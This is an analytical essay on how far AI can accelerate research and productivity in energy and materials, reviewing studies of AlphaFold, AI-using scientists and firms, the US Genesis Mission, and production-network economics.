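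The model may be too optimistic about energy and materials because it measures progress per dollar and assumes that money can relieve any bottleneck. Hiring twice as many engineers would not shorten a ten-year test to five years. However, AI can matter without a tenfold acceleration. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

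### Two views of how far AI can go

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a tenfold acceleration in biology. His essay is about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which goes well beyond the tools available before AGI. Even so, he lists five limits on it: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, the constraints that laws and people impose, and the laws of physics.

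Dario Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. One of his reasons is that some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because experiments take a certain amount of time and scientists have to repeat them. His forecast depends less on eliminating these delays than on running many projects at once, which he thinks is possible.

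Amodei's tenfold figure does not apply directly to energy. He says that medical inventions have an unusually good record of reaching people once they work, and that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power. New power stations and mines are likely to face similar opposition.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That is a fair question about the distant future, and Amodei agrees that intelligence will find ways around many limits over time, but this possibility is a weak basis for predicting what will happen before AGI.

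Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy each have their own speed limit. Factories had to change their layout, management and training before electric motors made them much more productive, which took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that societies should not let risky experiments expand rapidly just because AI could learn from them.

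*AI as Normal Technology* cites an August 2024 survey as evidence that AI is spreading slowly. The survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old. Some critics accept the paper's account of the early years but not its conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, but only "at first".

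For energy and materials, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the near future. Laboratories have to learn to use AI, then factories have to adopt what the laboratories discover, and both steps are slow. Their argument is less convincing for products that need no new equipment. For example, India sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in a single season, although many of the farmers surveyed did not change their plans.

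The main obstacle may even lie outside research. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, which followed American companies for more than four decades. It found that companies were getting at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, contrary to Bloom and colleagues, and that those ideas still helped them grow. Growth had slowed because of trends that affected all companies, whether or not they had new ideas. The study does not identify what caused those trends, but the Economic Innovation Group suspects that good ideas now spread more slowly from the leading companies to the rest. If so, AI could help companies invent much more while most of their competitors carried on as before.

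## Do scientists and firms that use AI produce more?

Scientists who use AI publish more papers than those who don't, and companies that adopt it file more patents. It is much harder to show that AI is the cause, or that the extra papers and patents lead to better technology. A 2024 study of materials scientists seemed to show both, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has since disavowed it.

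### The study MIT disowned

In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described an experiment with about a thousand scientists at a large company. Those given an AI tool for designing materials supposedly discovered 44% more materials, with output rising 81% among the best scientists. The paper also reported more patents and new products. Newspapers covered it, and economists and forecasters cited it widely.

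In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had carried out an internal review, whose outcome it keeps confidential, and asked the preprint website arXiv to withdraw the paper. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Outside critics questioned the claim that a single tool had worked on ceramics, glasses and polymers, and found the results suspiciously clear on almost every measure.

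The field lost what had looked like its best evidence on materials research. According to the paper, the company chose at random which teams got the tool first, so the results could not be explained by keener scientists adopting the tool earlier. The paper also reported results at each stage from new materials to products. The remaining evidence on materials comes mostly from single projects, such as A-Lab, which can't show how much a typical scientist gains from AI.

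Later works that cite the 44% figure add no support to it, because they all depend on the same data. Any forecast that used it needs a different figure. MIT's announcement removes the paper's evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it is not evidence that AI fails to help them.

### What AlphaFold changed

Some of the best evidence on a scientific AI tool comes from biology. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of protein shapes predicted by its AlphaFold2 model. Finding a single shape by experiment had often taken months or years. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses the sudden release to measure how the predictions affected research.

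Before 2021, experimenters had worked out the shapes of only about 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a curated database. AlphaFold offered much more new information about the other 92%. Hill and Stein therefore compared how the number of papers on each group changed between 2017 and 2024:

relative rise = (papers after ÷ papers before, for unsolved proteins) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, for solved proteins) − 1

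If research on both groups of proteins would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference is the effect of AlphaFold. Because the comparison is between proteins, it doesn't matter much if the most productive scientists were also the quickest to use AI.

Basic research on the unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the solved ones. The effect grew over time and exceeded 35% by 2024, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. By then, papers on the unsolved proteins were citing AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on the solved ones, which supports the view that AlphaFold caused the rise.

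A relative rise can occur without biologists doing more research in total. Suppose they wrote 100 papers on each group of proteins before the release, and afterwards wrote 110 on the unsolved proteins and 90 on the solved ones. The relative rise would be 22%, but the total would still be 200. Hill and Stein therefore describe their result as a change in the direction of research.

The rate at which experimenters solved new structures hardly changed. Hill and Stein found little sign that experimenters left the easy proteins to AlphaFold and moved on to those it predicts badly. Instead, many used the predictions in their experiments. Software usually needs a rough starting model to work out a protein's structure from X-ray measurements of its crystal. By the end of 2024, AlphaFold supplied this model for more than half of the new structures that had no similar solved protein. Other steps, such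 as growing a good crystal, may still have limited how many structures were solved.

Hill and Stein also found no statistically significant increase in early drug development for the previously unsolved proteins. They used a database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. Their explanation is that companies won't invest in a drug that targets a protein until biologists have established that the protein matters in a disease. If so, the effect may come later, since three and a half years is a short time in drug development.

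For materials, this suggests that free and accurate predictions can redirect basic research within a few years without affecting the applied work that follows. A list of predicted crystals would not necessarily have an effect of 15% to 40%, though. Cells already make the proteins that AlphaFold describes, while many predicted crystals may be impossible to make or may turn out to be disordered versions of known compounds. AlphaFold is also nearly as accurate as an experiment. However, a new battery material doesn't need clinical trials, so a useful prediction could lead to a product sooner than it would for a drug.

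Economists could study materials in the same way, by comparing research on the crystals in GNoME's list with research on similar compounds that just missed it, in the years since the list appeared in November 2023. That would replace some of the evidence lost with the MIT paper, although it would show the effect of one database and not of AI tools in general.

### Three times as many papers

*Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. *Nature* published the final version in 2026. The study covered six natural sciences, including chemistry and materials science, but excluded computer science and mathematics. A language model trained to recognise the use of AI methods from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers that had used them, or 0.75% of the total.

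Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, AI users averaged 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for non-users, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Young scientists who used AI led their first project after about 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. Teams on AI papers had about 1.3 fewer people, mostly because they had fewer junior members.

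Scientists with large budgets, good data and skilled students probably publish more anyway, and they can also take up new methods more easily, so we can't conclude that AI triples a scientist's output. Prolific scientists also have more chances to be counted as AI users. Suppose AI has no effect and a random 0.75% of papers use it. Half of all scientists write 3 papers in their careers and half write 30. If one AI paper makes a scientist a user, about 2% of the first group and 20% of the second will qualify. Users will then average 27 papers and everyone else 15, so users will seem 1.8 times as productive.

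Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers were similar, and the AI users still did better. Their conclusion that AI itself contributes to the advantage is reasonable, and the comparison removes some of the bias, but two scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition or in the laboratory they join next. The study gives good evidence that successful scientists use AI, but much weaker evidence of how much AI adds to their success.

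Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Their software turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together, and then measured how widely random batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than other batches. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Scientists who built on AI papers also engaged with one another's work 22% less.

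The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers are fewer than 1% of the total, so it would be hard for them to have shrunk science as a whole by that much. The likely cause, which matters more for materials research, is that AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Funding and a topic's original impact made almost no difference. Materials scientists, for example, have far more data on ordered crystals than on disordered ones, though many of the fastest lithium conductors are disordered. If AI attracts researchers to the best-documented problems, each of them could publish more while the field misses better materials elsewhere.

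Most of these results are about older methods. The most common techniques in the sample include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and early neural networks. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first papers to use generative AI, but they call this result preliminary.

### Faster writing and more preprints

Large language models can raise a scientist's output by helping with the writing, even without speeding up any experiments. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Science*, using about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They looked for statistical traces of AI writing in abstracts, then compared authors' output before and after the first trace with that of similar authors whose abstracts showed none.

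| Website | Main subjects | Rise in authors' output after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% |

The gains were largest for authors whose first language is probably not English. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the website, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the gain came from help with writing, which benefits scientists who used to spend weeks on their English.

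Faster writing alone could account for the whole rise on arXiv. If writing takes 27% of the time needed for a paper, making it instantaneous would let a scientist finish 37% more papers (1 ÷ (1 − 0.27) ≈ 1.37) without doing any experiment faster. The time saved could still go into extra research, but we can't tell from the number of preprints whether those papers contain as much research as before.

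Kusumegi and colleagues warn that their estimates may not show cause and effect. Authors choose whether to use AI, and the detection method misses those who heavily edit AI-generated text. Another problem is that the study dates adoption from an author's first preprint with traces of AI. An author who is about to post several papers is more likely to be counted as a new adopter, so a burst of work could look like a result of AI even if AI did not cause it.

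They also found that good writing has become a worse guide to quality. Papers with more complex language were more likely to get through peer review if they showed no traces of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Editors who once used careful prose as a rough sign of careful work now have to examine the research itself, which takes longer.

Authors who adopted language models cited more books, newer papers and less famous ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. A language model can help a chemist find obscure papers even if the chemist chose the subject because it has the thousands of measurements that another kind of model needs.

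Kusumegi and colleagues warn that large numbers of polished but weak papers could make scientists waste time separating real findings from the rest. Editors and reviewers may also rely more on an author's reputation or institution, which would reduce the advantage that better English gives lesser-known researchers.

More papers do not necessarily mean faster progress. Researchers can divide one result among several papers, and a paper about a battery that fails after a week counts as much as one about a battery that lasts for years. Citations are a slightly better measure, but they include criticism. Some of the chemists who cited A-Lab's paper thought its main claim was wrong. For energy and materials, the cost, lifetime or yield of the resulting product is more informative, though those data become available only years later.

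### Companies that adopt AI

Company records are closer to useful technology than preprints are, because companies have to sell something. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu) covers 2,600 publicly traded American companies and the 791,040 patents they applied for between 2011 and 2021. It uses records of when each company first installed an AI product, whereas earlier researchers often guessed which companies used AI from their job advertisements.

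Acharya and colleagues compared companies that adopted AI in each year with those that had not yet done so. After adoption, companies obtained more patents, and later patents cited these more often. The patents drew on more distant fields of technology, but a larger share of them also built on what the company already knew. The gains were not concentrated among large or high-tech companies. Focused companies gained more than diversified ones, and the researchers suspect this is because focused companies have more consistent data.

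Total factor productivity (TFP) rose by about 8.87% at adopting companies relative to the others. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Acharya and colleagues added up the changes at individual companies:

change in aggregate TFP = sum of (each company's share of output × its change in TFP)

As an illustration, if adopters produce 10% of output and become 8% more productive, while everyone else becomes 0.2% less productive, total productivity rises by 0.10 × 8% − 0.90 × 0.2%, or about 0.6%. Using real data, Acharya and colleagues estimate that AI raised aggregate TFP by 0.61% in a typical year after adoption.

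The 0.61% gain is most naturally read as a one-time rise in the level of productivity, because the method compares a company's average productivity before and after it adopts AI. Acharya and colleagues nevertheless set it beside forecasts of annual growth, such as Aghion and Bunel's median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year. A single gain of 0.61% would leave the economy 0.61% ahead after ten years, whereas the same gain every year would put it 6.3% ahead. The economy would reach the larger figure only if more companies kept adopting AI or adopters kept pulling further ahead.

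The main threat to the result is that companies choose when to adopt AI. A new chief executive might buy AI software, hire better engineers and close bad projects all in the same year. Acharya and colleagues made several checks:

- Patenting did not start to rise before adoption, as it would have if companies bought AI because they were already becoming more inventive.
- When the researchers assigned adoption dates at random, the effect disappeared.
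- The results for patents held when they predicted adoption from a company's hiring links in 2010 with universities that were strong in AI research.

The last check is the most useful, because links from 2010 can't be a response to later success. But it works only if those links affected patents solely through AI, and graduates of such universities may also be unusually good at statistics and software. Acharya and colleagues allowed for links to the top ten universities, which reduces this concern but probably doesn't eliminate it.

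Adopters also spent more on research and hired more inventors, so some of the extra patents came from extra effort. Acharya and colleagues report more innovation for a given effort, which is closer to a rise in research productivity. Productivity fell at companies without AI. If those companies lost customers to adopters, part of the 8.87% gap is a transfer between companies, and the comparison group is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI. The 0.61% estimate subtracts non-adopters' losses, so it is a better measure of the effect on the whole economy.

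Patents are also an imperfect measure of output, because they protect ideas that may be useful one day, and many of those ideas never become products. Acharya and colleagues cite Microsoft's search for a battery electrolyte as an example of AI-assisted invention. Microsoft applied for a patent on the resulting compositions, although the compound it made conducted ions far too poorly for a practical battery.

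In *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues study companies that invent AI rather than those that buy it. They used language models to find AI patents among more than seven million US patents from 1990 to 2024. They then matched each company that obtained an AI patent with similar companies that had none, and compared their productivity over the five years before and after the company's first AI patent. In their preliminary results, productivity rose at the inventing companies.

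In related work, the team identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists and traced the careers of more than 32,000 of their former students and postdocs. Companies that employed such people had 7% to 13% higher TFP. Acharya and colleagues' 8.87% falls within that range, but the two results do not confirm each other, because installing an AI product is very different from employing someone who could invent one. Elite researchers can also choose their employers and may prefer companies that are already doing well.

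Both studies suggest that companies with AI become more productive, and the timing of the gains makes it plausible that AI is part of the reason. Neither isolates energy or materials companies. Acharya and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and today's agents, so current tools could have a much larger effect than the ones they measured.

### The Genesis Mission as a live test

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect supercomputers, laboratories, data and AI systems. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website, it aims to "double the productivity and impact of American research and innovation within a decade". Progress towards that target could help show whether scientists and firms that use AI produce more.

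Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7.2% a year. If research productivity would otherwise keep halving every 13 years, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy, it would fall to 59% of its present level over that decade. AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would be without AI. In the earlier example from Benjamin Jones's model, machines that became ten times as productive would achieve this only if they also took over between a quarter and half of the research tasks that people do now.

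The mission's leader, Darío Gil, has described far larger gains, telling Congress of AI models that were 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Speedups this large are believable for a single calculation, such as estimating a crystal's energy, but not for a whole project.

By October 2026 the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects for the first year. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a virtual copy of its SPARC tokamak. Other projects will use AI to manage underground geothermal reservoirs, extract rare-earth elements and design enzymes. The larger awards run for three years (Liu, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending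 Headwinds*, 2026), so most of their results should arrive by about 2029.

These projects are small compared with the goal. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil wants to double the output of a national research effort that costs a trillion dollars a year. Even if the government spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be 0.5% of national research spending. The mission can reach its target only if scientists and companies outside the funded projects use its tools.

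#### How would anyone know?

In December 2025 Gil proposed to judge the mission by its computing power, the size and quality of its datasets, the ability of its AI models and the number of scientists who use them. These are sensible measures for a manager to track, but the mission could do well on all four without producing a better battery. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reports that the department was already deploying agents across its laboratories by December 2026. That is progress on adoption, but it doesn't show whether the agents improve research.

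When a congressman asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright how he would measure a doubling, Wright suggested looking at how quickly scientists find new drugs, or at whether $1 trillion buys research that would once have cost $2 trillion (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). The second measure rightly compares output with spending, but progress in research has no market price, so someone would have to define it first. If officials counted papers, they could report a large gain just because scientists now write faster with AI, even if technology advanced no faster.

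The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the Genesis Mission to have clearer goals. Its *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has 26 challenges. It praises the nuclear energy challenge, which aims to deliver reactors in half the time and cut their operating costs by more than half. Anyone can check those figures against the record of earlier reactors.

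Economists could also use the selection process to measure what the grants achieve. The department picked its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. If the department kept the reviewers' scores, economists could compare teams that narrowly won with teams that narrowly lost. The two groups should be about equally good, so a later difference in working prototypes or product costs would probably come from the award. But the comparison would measure the combined effect of money and AI, since the winners receive both.

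#### The dispute over funds

Critics say the mission takes money from other research. At a hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, accused it of imposing a "Genesis tax" on the Department of Energy's other programmes. Wright replied that it takes nothing from them because AI tools help every field of science. In November, Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

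The budget documents partly support Foster's complaint. The order that launched the mission came with no money, and the IFP found that most of the early funding came from the Department of Energy's regular budget. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* explains that $1.2 billion would move from that office to a new one for AI and quantum technology. Basic Energy Sciences, which funds much of the department's materials and chemistry research, would lose 20%, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

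The House of Representatives has so far resisted this request. Its spending bill gave the Office of Science $8.5 billion and the new AI office nothing. Wright is right that a good AI tool can help many fields, but physicists would still need funding for their time at an X-ray source. Cuts to experiments would also mean fewer of the new measurements needed to correct AI models' mistakes about real materials.

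The dispute affects how to judge the results. Suppose the government moves $1 billion from ordinary research to AI projects that produce twice as much per dollar. The net gain is the AI projects' output minus what the old research would have produced, so counting only the new discoveries would double the apparent gain. Counting relabelled work would also overstate the gain. Some of the $320 million in awards that the department announced for Genesis in December 2025 came from competitions it had opened in 2024, before the mission existed, and the results of those awards would probably have appeared without it.

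## How would gains in these fields spread to the rest of the economy?

If AI makes energy, materials or food cheaper to produce, the effect on the whole economy depends first on how much people spend on them. Americans spend about 5% of GDP on energy, so a 10% improvement in energy production would raise national productivity by only about half a percent. The gain could be larger if cheap energy or a new material made new products possible. It could also help AI development, which is short of electricity and memory chips, but expanding the supply of either takes years.

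### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up productivity gains from different industries:

growth of national TFP ≈ sum of (each industry's sales ÷ GDP × growth of its TFP)

Suppose energy sales equal 6% of GDP and energy producers become 10% more productive. National total factor productivity (TFP) would then rise by 0.06 × 10%, or 0.6%. This is a one-time increase in the level of TFP. If it took ten years, it would add about 0.06 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

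The 6% figure is illustrative but realistic. US energy spending was 4.8% of GDP in 2020 and 5.6% in 2021, according to CleanTechnica's *U.S. Inflation-Adjusted Energy Spending Increased 25% In 2021* (2023), which reproduces government figures.

The theorem works because producers can now supply the same energy with roughly 10% fewer workers, machines and materials, and other industries can use the resources saved. In a competitive economy, those resources are about equally valuable in any industry, as long as the gain is small.

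An industry's sales include what it sells to other industries, so the industries' ratios of sales to GDP add up to more than one, as *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains. For example, if a steelmaker sells $50 of steel to a carmaker, which sells a car for $100, GDP is $100 but total sales are $150. If both companies become 1% more productive, output rises by 1.5%, because the carmaker benefits from cheaper steel as well as its own improvement.

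Such gains are easy to count twice. Cheaper electricity makes aluminium cheaper, which makes cars cheaper, but the electricity industry's sales already reflect this, so adding the savings on cars to the 0.6% would be a mistake. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) avoids a similar error in its spending figures by leaving out the fuel that power stations buy to make electricity.

The theorem also implies that these fields would have to improve much faster to speed up national TFP growth noticeably. To add one percentage point to annual TFP growth through energy alone, energy producers would have to improve by about an extra 17% every year. Solar power, one of the fastest-improving energy technologies, has become cheaper by only about 10% a year. If energy, materials, food and water together had sales equal to 20% of GDP (an illustrative figure), all of them would have to improve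 by an extra five percentage points a year for the same gain.

These calculations assume that prices reflect the cost of production. Baqaee (2021), in *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics*, explains that when companies charge well above cost, moving resources between them can raise or lower output, even if technology doesn't change. He and Emmanuel Farhi found that such shifts accounted for about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2014. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) adds that when companies have costly debts and limited information, even an industry with small sales can have a large effect. Energy markets include regulated monopolies and pollution that nobody pays for, so the theorem gives only a rough estimate for them.

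### Why shortages hurt more than abundance helps

Walmart and the US electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that the same productivity change in either would have the same effect on GDP. But if Walmart closed, people could shop elsewhere, whereas a hospital or a steelworks can't easily replace electricity. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the theorem is accurate only for small changes. For large ones, the effect depends on how easily people can find substitutes.

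During the oil crises of the 1970s, for example, the price of oil rose from about $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $37 in 1980, as exporting countries restricted supply, and revolution and war in the Middle East disrupted it. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend. Oil sales were 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem implies a loss of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output.

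By 1979, however, oil sales had reached 7.6% of world GDP, because buyers paid far more rather than go without. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%. The 13% is uncertain, but this correction makes the loss 2.6 times as large whatever the true figure. In 1986, after the price collapsed, oil's share was back at its original level.

Baqaee and Farhi's simplest model gives the effect of a change in supply when workers can't move between industries:

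change in output ≈ s · a + ½ · s · (1 − s) · (1 − 1/ε) · a²

Here s is the industry's share of spending, a is the log change in its supply, and ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other goods can replace the industry's output. The first term is Hulten's theorem. If ε is below one, the second term is negative whether supply rises or falls, so it makes losses larger and gains smaller.

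The next table uses the exact version of this model for an economy that spends 6% of its income on energy. The figures are illustrative.

| Energy supply | Elasticity of 1 (Hulten's theorem is exact) | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | −4.1% | −5.7% | −14.8% |
| Falls by 10% | −0.6% | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| Rises by 10% | +0.6% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Doubles | +4.2% | +3.1% | +1.5% |
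| Becomes unlimited | No limit | +6.4% | +1.6% |

The elasticity makes little difference for changes of 10%, but it matters a great deal for large ones. With an elasticity of 0.2, halving the energy supply lowers output by almost ten times as much as doubling it would raise output. Even unlimited energy would make this economy less than 2% richer, because production still depends on other inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the same point about essential tasks.

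The gap narrows when people have time to adjust. If workers can move freely between industries and the elasticity is 0.2, halving energy producers' productivity lowers economic output by 5.3%, and doubling it raises output by 3.3%. Research improves technology gradually, so these figures are probably a better guide to AI's effect than the ones for a sudden change.

Cheaper energy also makes further progress in energy less valuable. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the supply cuts energy's share of spending from 6% to about 3%, so the next 10% gain adds only 0.3% to output. Similarly, spending across the US economy has shifted towards industries whose productivity grows slowly. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that TFP rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, but would have risen by 87% without this shift.

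Because losses reduce output more than equal gains raise it, an unsteady supply does harm even if it is adequate on average. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) shows that in an economy whose inputs are hard to replace, ups and downs in productivity that cancel out on average still lower expected output. A battery that made electricity more reliable could therefore be worth more than its effect on the average price suggests. Charles Jones of Stanford warns that, for the same reason, someone who used AI to damage one essential part of the economy could do a great deal of harm.

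### New products and new uses for energy

Hulten's theorem gives no weight to a product that doesn't exist yet. Nobody could buy a lithium-ion battery in 1990, so a forecast based on that year's sales would have put the value of better ones at zero. Economists can get a more accurate answer by updating the sales figures every year, but only once those sales have happened. Suppose a new material's sales rise steadily from nothing to 1% of GDP over 20 years while its productivity grows by 10% a year. Its average share is 0.5%, so it adds about 1% to TFP over the whole period, and a forecast based on sales at the start would have missed all of it.

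Some of these benefits reach unexpected industries. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, AI data centres are adopting high-voltage direct-current equipment that engineers developed for electric cars and renewable energy. They also need lithium-ion batteries, because their servers' power draw can change by more than half of full capacity within a second. The chemists who developed these batteries in the 1970s and 1980s could hardly have counted this use in an estimate of the batteries' value.

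Cheap energy can also make an existing process affordable for the first time, as in the table's two examples. The 3 kilowatt-hour (kWh) figure is typical of a good desalination plant, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Process | Electricity needed | Other costs | Total at 10 cents per kWh | Total at 2 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater | 3 kWh | $0.50 | $0.80 | $0.56 |
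| Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air | 2,000 kWh | $200 | $400 | $240 |

Electricity becomes 80% cheaper, but the water costs only 30% less and the carbon removal 40% less, because equipment and labour cost the same. Still, if a government pays $250 per tonne of carbon dioxide removed, the cheaper electricity turns a loss into a small profit, and an industry with almost no sales could grow quickly. A calculation based on the industry's present sales would leave out this growth.

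Cheap energy could help or hurt recycling. It helps processes that need a lot of heat, such as breaking mixed plastics down into their chemical ingredients. But recycling aluminium takes only about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore, so cheap electricity would help smelters more than the recyclers they compete with.

These channels could make the total gain several times larger than an estimate based on Hulten's theorem, but nobody can calculate their effect in advance because it depends on products and prices that don't exist yet.

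### AI's demand for power, chips and memory

Progress in energy and materials could also speed up AI, which could then do more research. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. World electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres accounted for 1.5% of world demand. The IEA expects their share to reach about 3% by 2030, when they would use around 950 TWh, slightly more than Japan uses today.

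The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year, but AI's total energy use has kept growing. More people now use AI, and a task done by an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

The world is not about to run out of energy for computers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and that natural resources account for less than 5% of income. It is harder to get enough power to a particular site soon enough. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, with a timeline of up to about six years.

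Some American data centre developers are building their own gas power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection. To supply a data centre reliably, they have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so building a power station may not be any faster than waiting for the grid.

Cooling is a problem too. By 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Operators have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 domestic gas boilers produce.

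Memory is currently one of the tightest limits. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data very quickly, and demand for it has led to shortages in other industries (Howell 2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*). Samsung expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028, and is committing 60% to 70% of its capacity to multi-year contracts (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). The chief executive of SK Hynix, another large producer, thinks the shortage could last until about 2030 (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Micron, a third producer, had already committed most of its 2027 supply by October 2026 (Swain 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

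Memory companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, so their forecasts may overstate the shortage. But the IEA, which doesn't sell chips, also expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Howell warns that the industry could later have too much capacity, which gives companies a reason not to build factories too quickly.

### How much can AI ease its own limits?

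The clearest measured gains come from software. In 2016 Google DeepMind reported that an AI system had cut the energy used for cooling in a Google data centre by 40%, which reduced the centre's total energy overhead by 15%. If cooling and other overheads add 12% to the electricity the computers use, that saves about 1.6% of the centre's electricity. In 2025 the company reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which freed an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%.

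These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they are small compared with the growth in demand. If computing capacity grew only as fast as data centres' electricity use, a 0.7% gain would equal about 16 days of growth.

Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AI could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours. Other specialists dispute whether it does this better than existing software, and a factory still has to make the chip either way.

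AI companies may do more for energy technology as customers than through research. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, and one operator has ordered a battery with four times the energy capacity of the previous record-holder. If Wright's law holds, the extra production should make later batteries cheaper. Demand from AI might then make prices fall faster than their past yearly trend, even if AI had not helped to invent anything.

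One turn of the loop starts with an AI-assisted improvement and ends when researchers have more computing power to use. How long this takes depends on what AI improves. The rough estimates below are based on the bottlenecks Kauf lists and the usual development times for chips and new materials.

| What AI improves | What has to happen next | Length of one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software for existing computers | Testing and installation | Weeks to months |
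| The design of a chip | Manufacturing, testing and installation | 2 to 4 years |
| The supply of power or memory from known technology | Building factories, power stations and lines, then data centres | 2 to 6 years |
| A new material or source of power | Scale-up and approval, then factories and deployment | 15 years or more |

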